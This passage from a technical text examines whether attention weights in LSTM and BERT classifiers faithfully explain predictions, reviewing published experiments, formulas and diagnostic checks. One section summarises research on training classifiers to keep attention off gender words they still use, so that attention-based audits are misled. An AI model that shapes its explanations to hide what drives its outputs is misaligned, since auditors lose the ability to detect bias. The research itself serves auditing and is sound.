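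In longer texts, the weights have even more freedom to vary. A text of $T$ tokens has $T$ weights, constrained by only two equations. The weights must sum to 1, and the weighted mean they produce must equal the logit. For a film review of 179 tokens, that usually leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the prediction, as long as none becomes negative.

The same algebra shows why removing the darkest word can have so little effect. Setting the weight of position $k$ to zero and rescaling the others changes the logit by

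$$
\Delta z = \frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k}\,(z - s_k)
$$

For "waste" this is 9 × 0.0475, or about 0.43. The first factor grows with the weight, but a position with most of the weight also pulls the overall logit toward its own, which makes the second factor small. The effect is large only if the other positions would have led to a different answer.

### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that a trained BiLSTM could make the same prediction with different attention weights. The classifier gave a film review containing "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being favourable, with a heavy weight on "waste". With another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, the probability was still 0.01.

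They reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested both expectations on seven binary classification datasets and on some question-answering and inference tasks.

For the first, they compared the weights with gradient scores and with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one word is deleted. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of words in a text, counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order, subtracts those they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. A τ of 0.34 means that the rankings agree on about two pairs in three, while a τ of 0 is what chance would give. The ranges in the table cover the two classes:

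| Dataset | τ with gradients, BiLSTM | τ with gradients, non-recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SST (single sentences from film reviews) | 0.34–0.36 | 0.60–0.61 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Tweets about drug side effects | 0.47–0.49 | 0.72–0.73 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.07–0.21 | 0.75–0.79 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.76–0.78 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.40–0.42 | 0.75 |
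| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 0.46–0.47 | 0.77 |

The non-recurrent encoder processes each word without its neighbours. With the same kind of attention, its weights agreed with the gradients far better than the BiLSTM's did on every dataset. This suggests that the weak agreement in the BiLSTM comes mostly from how it mixes information across words, not from attention itself. Results were similar when attention weights were compared with leave-one-out scores, with τ between 0.06 and 0.47 for the BiLSTM. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

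Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, object to Kendall's τ because most words in a long text have tiny weights whose order is largely noise, and τ counts a pair of such words as heavily as a pair at the top. Using Pearson correlation, which accounts for the size of the weights, they found an average of 0.71 between attention and gradients for an ordinary LSTM on SST, and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where τ had been close to zero for one class. Readers of a heat map mostly notice the few darkest words, so τ probably overstates the disagreement they would see. On Amazon product reviews, though, the Pearson correlation was only 0.43.

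To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output, which with two classes is the change in probability. For the review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. Across the datasets, they found many texts in which one word had a very high weight but shuffling made little difference to the output.

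Attention weights can still matter for some texts when the median change is small. When Tutek and Šnajder randomly permuted the attention weights in their own trained BiLSTMs, F1 fell by 5.0 points on SST and 13.4 points on IMDB, so the weights must have mattered for a good number of the IMDB reviews.

Shuffling is a blunt method, so Jain and Wallace also searched for what they call adversarial weights. For each text, an optimiser looked for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

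$$
\text{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \beta_i \ln\frac{\beta_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \beta_i}{2}
$$

The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, for weights that share no position. It is 0.53 between the "waste" map and the "was" map in the invented example. For many real texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. It succeeded somewhat less often when a single word had most of the weight, but there were many exceptions in every dataset.

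On the diabetes records, by contrast, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal when the classifier predicted diabetes, and the search found only weights similar to the original. When it predicted no diabetes, almost any weights gave much the same output. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few tokens indicate the diagnosis with high precision. That would explain the difference, because if only a handful of some 1,900 positions have a high $s_i$, the weighted mean, and so the logit, can be high only when the weight is on them. Tutek and Šnajder found an even stronger dependence, with F1 on these records falling to zero whenever they replaced the learned weights.

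### Removing weights instead of moving them

Serrano and Smith, working independently, set the largest attention weight in each text to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their main models were hierarchical attention networks with gated recurrent units, trained to sort texts into five or ten classes. Each weight they removed applied to a whole sentence.

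Zeroing the sentence with the highest attention weight flipped 9.2% of decisions on Yahoo questions, 10.3% on Amazon reviews, 10.4% on Yelp reviews and 14.4% on IMDB reviews. Zeroing a random sentence flipped between 1.8% and 5.4%, so a high weight does indicate importance to some degree. But in at least 85% of texts, the decision stayed the same without the sentence that an attention map would shade darkest, even though an average text had only 4 to 16 sentences. This may be partly because texts repeat information. Several sentences in a question about sport, for example, can each be enough to reveal its topic.

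They then removed weights one at a time, starting with the largest, until the decision flipped. A good ranking would flip it after only a few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually took fewer removals than a random order, but often far more than ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking flipped the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by weight times gradient was often slightly better than ranking by gradient alone.

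The equation for the logit shows why the product works well. With the states fixed, the gradient of $z$ with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $w \cdot h_i$, so the product $\alpha_i\,(w \cdot h_i)$ is exactly what position $i$ adds to the logit. The only other term is the constant $b_o$. Serrano and Smith used the probability of the predicted class instead of a binary logit, but the principle is similar. An engineer can shade a text by this product with almost no extra computation, and the shading then shows whether each position raises or lowers the logit. However, the state at each position also contains information from other words, so the shading still describes positions rather than individual words.

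How much the encoder mixed information between words mattered here too. In networks with attention directly over words, decisions flipped much sooner when the encoder combined only close neighbours than when it was recurrent. Without an encoder, they flipped even sooner, and the attention ranking was about as good as the gradient ranking or better.

Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, and they leave open that it may be interpretable in other ways. This is narrower than the claim that attention is not explainable, which the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) attributes to their work. They also chose an easy test for attention to pass, because they asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, not the words of the text.

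### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention maps are easily misused but dispute what the adversarial weights prove. The attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the network. An optimiser that sets the weights freely for each text may find weights that no trained attention layer would produce. They argue that such weights can't count as an equally good explanation of a model that never computed them.

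They also argue that an explanation need not be unique, and that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". With 179 tokens and a single output number, other weightings are bound to exist, but they don't make the original map false.

In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests. In the simplest, they retrained the LSTM with equal weights on all positions to see whether it needed attention. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much the attention maps vary from this alone. On SST the maps were surprisingly stable. On diabetes records without the diagnosis, they varied so much that the adversarial maps, which are deliberately made to differ from the original, looked less remarkable.

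A third test takes the weights out of the LSTM and uses them to guide a simple network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights mark informative words, the simple network should do well with them. The table gives the F1 scores for this test and for the retrained LSTM:

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 | 0.964 | 0.942 |
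| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 | 0.960 | 0.934 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 | – | – |
| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 | – | – |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 | – | – |
| Word-by-word network, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 | – | – |

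Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from their remaining tests because attention barely helped classification on them. Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations of their seven classification datasets on one of these, 20 Newsgroups.

However, a model can use attention without needing it. When Tutek and Šnajder replaced the attention weights in a trained LSTM with equal weights, F1 fell by 2.3 points on AG News and 10.0 points on IMDB. In the table, models retrained with equal weights lose only 0.4 and 2.3 points. The two groups trained separate models, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap suggests that a network trained with equal weights from the start learns to compensate. Retraining therefore can't show whether an already trained classifier uses its attention weights.

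The fourth test replaces the free optimiser with a trained adversary. This is a complete LSTM with one set of parameters for all texts, which learns to match the original model's outputs while moving its attention elsewhere. For each text, its loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |\hat{y}_{a,c} - \hat{y}_{b,c}| - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)
$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ the original model and $c$ a class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two sets of weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. With this restriction, Wiegreffe and Pinter got less extreme maps for a given change in output than the separate search for each text had produced. They call the earlier picture of easy manipulation a considerable exaggeration. On diabetes records, an average divergence of 0.646 reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690.

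Their IMDB results fit that description less well. One adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905, slightly above the original model's. So a self-consistent LSTM can be as accurate as the ordinary one and produce almost completely different attention maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter respond with results from the word-by-word network, which had an F1 on IMDB of 0.905 with the ordinary LSTM's weights and 0.700 with adversarial ones. Ordinary training had therefore put the weight on words that carry information about the label.

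That is good evidence that learned weights aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show which words the LSTM relied on. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, a faithful explanation has to match the process inside the model being explained, whereas the simple network tests whether certain words are informative to a different model. The adversarial LSTM classifies reviews just as well even though its weights fail the simple network's test.

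Tutek and Šnajder reproduced the adversarial training and found it hard to interpret for two other reasons. An adversary trained to copy the original model's outputs also copies its mistakes, which pushes it toward similar patterns in the data and possibly toward similar attention. Also, without knowing which words are relevant, we can't tell whether a very different attention map is wrong or equally reasonable.

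### What the two sides conceded

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth about a network, and that how strongly attention should correlate with them is a matter of judgement. They also accept that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, and that other forms of attention could behave differently. They limit their conclusion mainly to recurrent encoders.

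Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation experiments convincing. They also confirm that adversarial maps exist for LSTMs on some datasets, and say this should concern anyone who wants attention to provide the one true, faithful explanation of a decision. Much of their defence applies to people who want a plausible explanation. Someone who has to say what a classifier actually used needs a faithful one, and the two papers disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest.

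*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which takes a mathematical approach to the question, notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments. Part of the dispute can be settled without them, because the formula for a weighted mean implies that, for fixed hidden states, other weightings give the same logit, whatever the dataset. How much this matters in practice depends on how similar the per-position logits are, which has to be measured on a particular model.

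According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers worry at all about whether attention is faithful when saliency methods, which score the input words directly, already exist.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

The adversaries so far had no particular words to conceal. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to keep attention away from chosen words while still using them. They were responding to audits in which researchers had used attention on words like "she" as evidence of gender bias in occupation classifiers. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

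$$
R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)
$$

The set $I$ contains the positions of the words to hide. The penalty is 0.69λ if these words have half the attention, and it approaches zero as their share of the attention approaches zero.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data so that gender would be a useful clue. A BiLSTM then classified 96.4% of biographies correctly and put 50.3% of its attention on gender words. When training penalised attention to those words, accuracy stayed at 96.4%, but their share of attention fell to 0.08%. A BiLSTM without access to the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model was almost certainly still using them. In a study, people who saw such manipulated maps believed that the biased model did not rely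 on gender.

In a more extreme case, pronouns alone determined the label. Accuracy stayed at 100% while the attention on pronouns fell from 96.8% to practically nothing, although a BiLSTM without the pronouns reached only 63.3%. Accuracy did fall in one task, which paired each film review with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. It dropped from 76.9% to 60.6% when the penalty moved attention away from the review.

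Pruthi and colleagues found that recurrent connections carry information from the hidden words to neighbouring positions, where attention can use it. If a model's design blocks this route, the vectors of the hidden words tend to grow instead. A weight of 0.01 on a position with a logit of 300 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a position with a logit of 3. A simple model without mixing between positions still reached 99.2% on the pronoun task with 0.8% of its attention on the pronouns.

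An engineer who trained a classifier in the ordinary way has no reason to expect such a penalty. But an auditor who receives someone else's model can't tell from the attention map whether one was used, so low attention on a sensitive word isn't evidence that the model ignores that word.

### Training for more faithful attention

If similar hidden states make the attention weights interchangeable, training can try to keep the states distinct. Suppose the per-position logits of "the film was a waste" were 0.0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 and −3.3. With 0.9 of the weight on "waste", the probability is 0.05, as before. But moving the 0.9 to "was" now gives 0.46, and zeroing "waste" gives 0.50. The attention map is now informative because the neutral positions no longer produce a negative prediction on their own.

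Mohankumar and colleagues measure the similarity of hidden states by their conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all states in the text. It is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. Ordinary LSTMs had a conicity of 0.46 to 0.77 on eight text classification datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.25 for vectors pointing in random directions. Adding conicity to the training loss lowered their conicity to between 0.05 and 0.24 and changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.6 percentage points.

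In the resulting "Diversity LSTM", shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more than in the ordinary LSTM, and removing states in order of attention flipped decisions after fewer removals. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention, compared with 3.1% of the Diversity LSTM's. Human judges preferred the Diversity LSTM's attention maps for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews.

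The shuffling and removal results are evidence about faithfulness, but the judges' preferences and the lower attention to punctuation show only that the maps became more plausible. The state at a full stop may well hold a summary of the preceding sentence, in which case the old map described the old model correctly.

A stricter variant takes each new hidden state and subtracts its component along the mean of the earlier ones. It was less reliable, and accuracy on the diabetes records fell from 92.3% to 87.1%.

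Tutek and Šnajder instead penalized the distance between each hidden state and its own word embedding. With this penalty, permuting a trained model's attention weights lowered F1 by 18.0 points on SST and 43.3 points on IMDB, compared with 5.0 and 13.4 points without it. The penalty lowered F1 with the learned weights by only 0.7 and 1.2 points. Another version, which also trained the LSTM to restore masked words, had a similar but usually smaller effect on these two datasets.

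They warn that their remedy is not foolproof, and a preliminary test with deeper networks supports the caution. In an ordinary three-layer LSTM, permuting the attention weights lowered F1 by just 0.7 points on SST and 1.4 points on IMDB. An attention map from a deep LSTM may therefore explain even less about the prediction than one from a single layer.

Chrysostomou and Aletras left the encoder unchanged and multiplied each term of the weighted sum by a learned score that depends only on the word, not its context. They then deleted words from the input, most important first, until the decision flipped. In LSTMs without the score, this took an average of 56% of the text when words were ranked by attention weight, and 44% when they were ranked by weight times gradient. With the simplest version of the score, these figures fell to 48% and 20%.

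The plain weights gained little, and they got worse by another measure. Deleting the single word with the highest weight flipped 4.8% of decisions instead of 6.2%. This is expected, because the word's own score now also determines how much its position counts, and a map of the weights leaves that score out. Weight times gradient includes the score, so it is the right quantity to map for such a model.

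All of these methods produce a new classifier, so a clear attention map obtained this way describes the retrained model, which may make different mistakes from the one already in use.

### Tests to run on a trained classifier

The following checks need only the model, some held-out texts and, for the last two, additional training runs:

1. Compute $s_i$ for every position. If all the values in a text are on the same side of the decision threshold (a logit of 0 for a probability of 0.5), no weighting could have changed the decision. The share of such texts shows how often the map is irrelevant to the verdict.
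2. Shuffle the weights of each text 100 times and record the median change in probability, separately for each predicted class. The diabetes records show that attention can matter for one class and not for the other.
3. Set the largest weight to zero, rescale the rest, and count how many decisions flip. Do the same with a randomly chosen position for comparison.
4. Rank the positions by weight and by weight times gradient. If the top few differ, use the second ranking, and compare it with scores computed on the input words themselves.
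5. Retrain the model with several random seeds and compare the maps. If the darkest word changes from one seed to the next while the predictions agree, it may say little about the task, even if each map is correct for its own model.
6. Retrain with equal weights. If F1 doesn't fall, the task doesn't need attention, and the simpler model is one less thing to explain.

When an attention map is nearly flat, the code is worth checking first. Tutek and Šnajder found that dot-product attention, another common form, always ended up with equal weights under their software's default starting values. It produced sensible weights once they changed how the query vector was initialized.

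The per-position logits are especially useful for diagnosing false negatives. Suppose the classifier gives "not a waste of time" a logit of −0.85, with per-position logits of 1.2, 0.5, −1.4, −0.3 and 0.3 and weights of 0.1, 0.05, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.05. Equal weights would have given a logit of 0.06 and a probability just above 0.5, so the weight on "waste" caused the error. If all five logits had been negative, as in "the film was a waste", no change to the attention weights could have made the prediction positive, and the engineer would have to look for the cause in the encoder or the training data.

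## Reading attention in BERT classifiers

An LSTM classifier with one attention layer gives each position a single weight, so each text has only one attention map. BERT-base computes 144 grids of weights for every text, or nearly 38 million numbers at its maximum length of 512 tokens. Shading the words of a review by "BERT's attention" requires picking a layer, picking or averaging the heads, choosing which part of each grid to read, and deciding what to do with tokens that aren't words. Different choices can produce very different maps of the same prediction.

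### The choices behind a map

Many libraries compute attention with fused code such as FlashAttention, which processes the text in blocks and never stores a complete grid of attention weights. Depending on the library and its version, a request for the weights may then fail, return nothing or trigger a switch to slower code. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, loading the model with the "eager" attention setting keeps the weights. Each row of a grid should sum to 1. If the rows don't, the model is probably still in training mode, in which dropout randomly zeroes some weights and enlarges the others.

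Each row of an attention map contains the weights that one position uses to average the value vectors of all positions. The [CLS] row shows how much weight [CLS] puts on each token, and the [CLS] column shows how much weight each token puts on [CLS]. The two are easy to mix up in code. The usual classifier uses only the final vector at [CLS] and discards the vectors at other positions, so the [CLS] row is the only row in the last layer that can affect the prediction.

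The last-layer [CLS] row is the most common choice for an attention map. But gradient measurements by Brunner and colleagues showed that the earlier layers have already thoroughly mixed information from different words by that point. Earlier layers work on less mixed vectors, but their output reaches the final [CLS] vector only through all the layers above. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) compared BERT-base's attention weights before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks. The last two layers changed most in all but one task, which is another reason to look at the later layers.

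Averaging the twelve heads of a layer gives a single row of weights but can hide a specialised head. If one head puts 0.9 of its weight on "not" and the other eleven each put 0.02 on it, the average is 0.09, and "not" may not stand out. Choosing the head that looks most sensible instead risks picking a pattern that arose by chance, as does searching through LSTM cells.

The engineer then has to turn scores for word pieces into scores for words. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) adds up the weights that go to a word's pieces and averages the weights that come from them, so each row still sums to 1. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead gives a word the highest score among its pieces. Suppose the three pieces of "unwatchable" have weights of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, and "dull" is a single piece with a weight of 0.20. Adding gives "unwatchable" a score of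 0.30, so it is shaded darker than "dull". Taking the maximum gives it 0.15, so it is shaded paler.

[CLS] and [SEP] often receive most of a head's attention weight. A map that includes them shows the other words in pale colors, so many people remove the two tokens and rescale the rest. If [SEP] has 0.6 and [CLS] has 0.2, rescaling multiplies every word's weight by five, and a word with 0.08 ends up with 0.4. The words keep their ranking, but the reader can no longer tell that they all had little weight unless the removed share is printed next to the map.

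### Where the weight goes

Clark and colleagues ran about 1,000 Wikipedia segments, each of at most 128 tokens, through pre-trained BERT-base. Each segment contained two paragraphs and so two [SEP] tokens. These two tokens received more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with the roughly 1.6% they would get if attention were spread equally. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS], and those in the last layers to full stops and commas.

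Four other heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. A few matched specific grammatical relations well. In one head in layer 8, direct objects put their largest weight on the correct verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. No single head matched grammar well overall. The best one picked the correct grammatical partner for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for the fixed-distance rule.

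Kovaleva and colleagues looked at fine-tuned models and sorted the grids into five types:

- vertical stripes, where every position puts weight on the same token
- diagonals, where each position puts weight on its neighbours
- a mixture of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, where each of two sentences keeps to itself
- heterogeneous grids, which have no fixed structure.

They labelled about 400 grids by hand and trained an image classifier, which reached an F1 of 0.86, to label the rest. Between 32% and 61% of the grids were heterogeneous, depending on the task. They treat these shares as an upper bound on the proportion of heads that might capture anything beyond neighbours and separators.

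They also checked whether the stripes fell on meaningful words, such as nouns, verbs or negations, and found them almost entirely on [CLS] and [SEP]. On one question-answering task, fine-tuning increased some heads' attention to negation words, but it remained negligible next to the attention on the special tokens. In the last layer's [CLS] row, which is the row most people plot, [SEP] had the most weight on four of the seven tasks, including sentiment, and punctuation had the most on the other three. An engineer who plots that row for "not a waste of time" should therefore expect mostly [SEP].

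The pattern depends on the input. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found very little attention on either special token when the text was source code.

### Why a head would put its weight on [SEP]

The softmax function makes the weights in each row sum to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Clark and colleagues suggest that weight on [SEP] acts as a "no-op", a way for the head to do nothing.

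Clark and colleagues found evidence against the idea that [SEP] collects a summary of its segment for other heads to use. If it did, the [SEP] position should draw on many words, but in the heads they examined it put more than 90% of its weight on itself and the other [SEP]. The head that links objects to verbs supports a different explanation, that heads attend to [SEP] when their function doesn't apply. In that head, words that aren't nouns put most of their weight on [SEP]. Clark and colleagues also computed how much BERT's pre-training loss would change with each attention weight. From layer 5 upward, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small.

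A large attention weight can thus have almost no effect, and a head with a readable pattern can also be irrelevant to the task. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads whose weights linked words in the same semantic frame, such as a verb and its buyer or seller. They disabled heads by replacing the learned weights with equal ones. Disabling either of these two heads didn't lower accuracy on any task. Disabling certain other heads raised it by up to 1.2 percentage points, and disabling the whole first layer raised it by 3.2 points on one task. Those gains are the largest from many trials, so chance probably explains part of them.

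*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) compared attention maps with the results of pruning, which removes heads a model can do without. Heads that consistently survived pruning were hardly more likely than the others to have a heterogeneous attention pattern (correlation 0.015), so a head's attention map is a poor guide to how much the classifier relies on that head.

### Correcting for the length of the vectors

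An attention weight is only half of a product. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$
y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O
$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to this head. Position $j$'s contribution is the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. A weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.2 contributes 0.14, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5.

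Vector lengths vary this much in some heads. In the head with the widest relative spread, Kobayashi and colleagues found lengths from 0.96 to 12.66, although a typical vector in an average head was within about 22% of the mean. They used nearly the same Wikipedia segments as Clark and colleagues and found that larger attention weights tend to go with shorter vectors on the special tokens. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for everything else. After the correction, [SEP] contributed little, as expected under the no-op explanation.

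The correction also affects ordinary words. More frequent words tended to have shorter vectors (the rank correlation between vector length and frequency rank was 0.75, with rank 1 the most frequent), but their attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency. BERT thus appears to discount words like "of" mainly by giving them short vectors, which an uncorrected map leaves out.

However, a vector's length doesn't measure its direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, or push the [CLS] vector in a direction that doesn't affect the output. Correcting for length also doesn't make the heavily used heads readable, since most of them still lack an interpretable pattern, according to the survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020).

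### Making the map depend on the class

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient shows whether a position raises or lowers the logit of a class, in BERT as in an LSTM. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, use this form for the last layer's [CLS] row:

$$
s_j = \alpha_j \, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \alpha_j}
$$

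The logit $y_c$ belongs to class $c$. The formula is closely related to the previous correction. If $g_c$ is the gradient of $y_c$ with respect to the head's output at [CLS], then $\partial y_c / \partial \alpha_j = g_c \cdot f(x_j)$, and so

$$
s_j = g_c \cdot \big(\alpha_j f(x_j)\big)
$$

The norm-based score takes the length of the weighted vector, whereas the gradient-weighted score takes only the part that raises or lowers the logit of class $c$, multiplied by the strength of that effect. In this invented example, a head puts nearly all of its [CLS] row on four tokens of a review, vectors have two numbers instead of 768, and the gradient for "favourable" is (1, 0):

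| Token | Weight $\alpha_j$ | Vector $f(x_j)$ | Weighted length | Gradient-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.05 | (6, 0) | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| film | 0.15 | (0, 4) | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| waste | 0.10 | (−4, 3) | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| [SEP] | 0.70 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.14 | +0.08 |

[SEP] has the largest raw attention weight, "film" has the longest vector, and "waste" has the largest gradient-weighted score in magnitude, which is negative. Despite its length, the vector at "film" has no effect on the logit in this example.

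Chen and colleagues use the logit of the predicted class. For a false negative, that is the wrong class, so an engineer will usually learn more from the logit of the correct class minus that of the predicted class. A negative score then marks a position that pushed the prediction away from the correct class. If the software averages the heads, it should multiply each head's attention by its gradient first, because the same position can raise the logit through one head and lower it through another. Some versions also discard negative scores, which removes the evidence that explains a false negative.

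The gradient describes only the effect of a small change around the current weights. It may be close to zero for a word that matters, such as when another word would be enough for the same verdict. The score also covers only one layer, where each position already mixes information from several words. Chen and colleagues found at best moderate agreement with words marked by experts, but this comparison tests plausibility rather than what the classifier relies on.

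### Rollout, or following attention through the layers

Attention patterns in a single layer can be misleading about input words. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) used gradients to trace each head's output back to the input tokens, and the stripes and diagonals seen in the attention maps largely faded. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, which traces attention back without gradients by multiplying the attention matrices of all layers.

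They first average the heads of layer $l$ into one matrix $\bar{A}^{(l)}$. The residual connection also carries each position's old vector forward, so they mix in the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

$$
\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}
$$

The map is the [CLS] row of $R$. In a two-layer model with the tokens [CLS], a and b, for example, the [CLS] row of the last layer might be (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). A map of that layer would show b as three times as important as a. But if the first layer's rows are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for [CLS] and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for both a and b, the position of b attends mostly to a in that layer.

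With half the weight on the residual connection, the last-layer [CLS] row becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The first-layer rows become (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). Rollout multiplies each entry of the last-layer row by the first-layer row of the same position and adds up the results:

| Position passed through | Last-layer weight | First-layer row | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
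| [CLS] | 0.6 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.42, 0.12, 0.06) |
| a | 0.1 | (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | (0.005, 0.09, 0.005) |
| b | 0.3 | (0.05, 0.4, 0.55) | (0.015, 0.12, 0.165) |
| Sum | 1.0 | | (0.44, 0.33, 0.23) |

Token a now scores 0.33 and token b 0.23, whereas the last-layer reading ranked b above a. More than a third of a's score comes through b's position.

The upper layer must be on the left of each product because its [CLS] row determines how the lower rows are combined. Chen and colleagues write the product in the reverse order, from the first layer to the last. This may be only a notation error, but code that followed it literally would start from the first layer's [CLS] row and combine the last-layer rows of all three positions, even though those of a and b have no effect on the prediction. If both were (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the reversed product would be (0.435, 0.185, 0.38), which would rank b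 above a again.

The ranking also depends on the balance between attention and the residual connection. In the example, a weight of 0.8 on the residual connection gives 0.125 for a and 0.133 for b, which flips the ranking again. *GMAR* (2025), which combines rollout with gradient-based weights for the heads of image models, uses $A + I$ without the halves. This doubles each matrix but keeps the balance equal, so the ranking doesn't change. Abnar and Zuidema chose equal shares because the layer adds the two vectors, but these can differ in length, and the method doesn't measure how much the residual connection contributes in a given layer.

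Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats its results as properties of the rollout matrices, not of the exact hidden states. Rollout scores are never negative, so they can't show "not" reversing the effect of "waste". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that they also don't depend on the class.

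Abnar and Zuidema mainly tested attention rollout on a small six-layer Transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Rollout agreed with the effects of blanking out words much better than the last layer's raw attention weights did. In a fine-tuned sentiment model, neither agreed well with gradients. In one example, the verb-prediction model chose the wrong form, and rollout gave a high score to a plural noun that wasn't the verb's subject. Making that noun singular flipped the decision. This change in output is stronger evidence than the rollout map that the model relied on the noun, but the map was useful for suggesting which word to change.

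Attention flow, proposed in the same paper as rollout, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from the final [CLS] position to each input token. In the three-token example, it gives 0.60 for a and 0.45 for b, the same order as rollout. It is much slower on long texts because its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

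### How many maps fit the same output

A central point in the 2019 dispute over LSTM attention was that many different attention weightings can give the same prediction. Brunner and colleagues proved a stricter version of this for BERT, in which the attention head's entire output vector stays the same, not just the final logit.

Take one row $a$ of a head's attention grid in a text of $n$ tokens. The head's output at that position is $aT$, where row $j$ of the matrix $T$ is the vector $f(x_j)$ from the norm-based formula without its constant term. The value vectors have only 64 numbers each, so $T$ has a rank of at most 64, however many columns it has. A change $\delta$ in the row leaves the output as it was if it satisfies

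$$
\delta T = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0
$$

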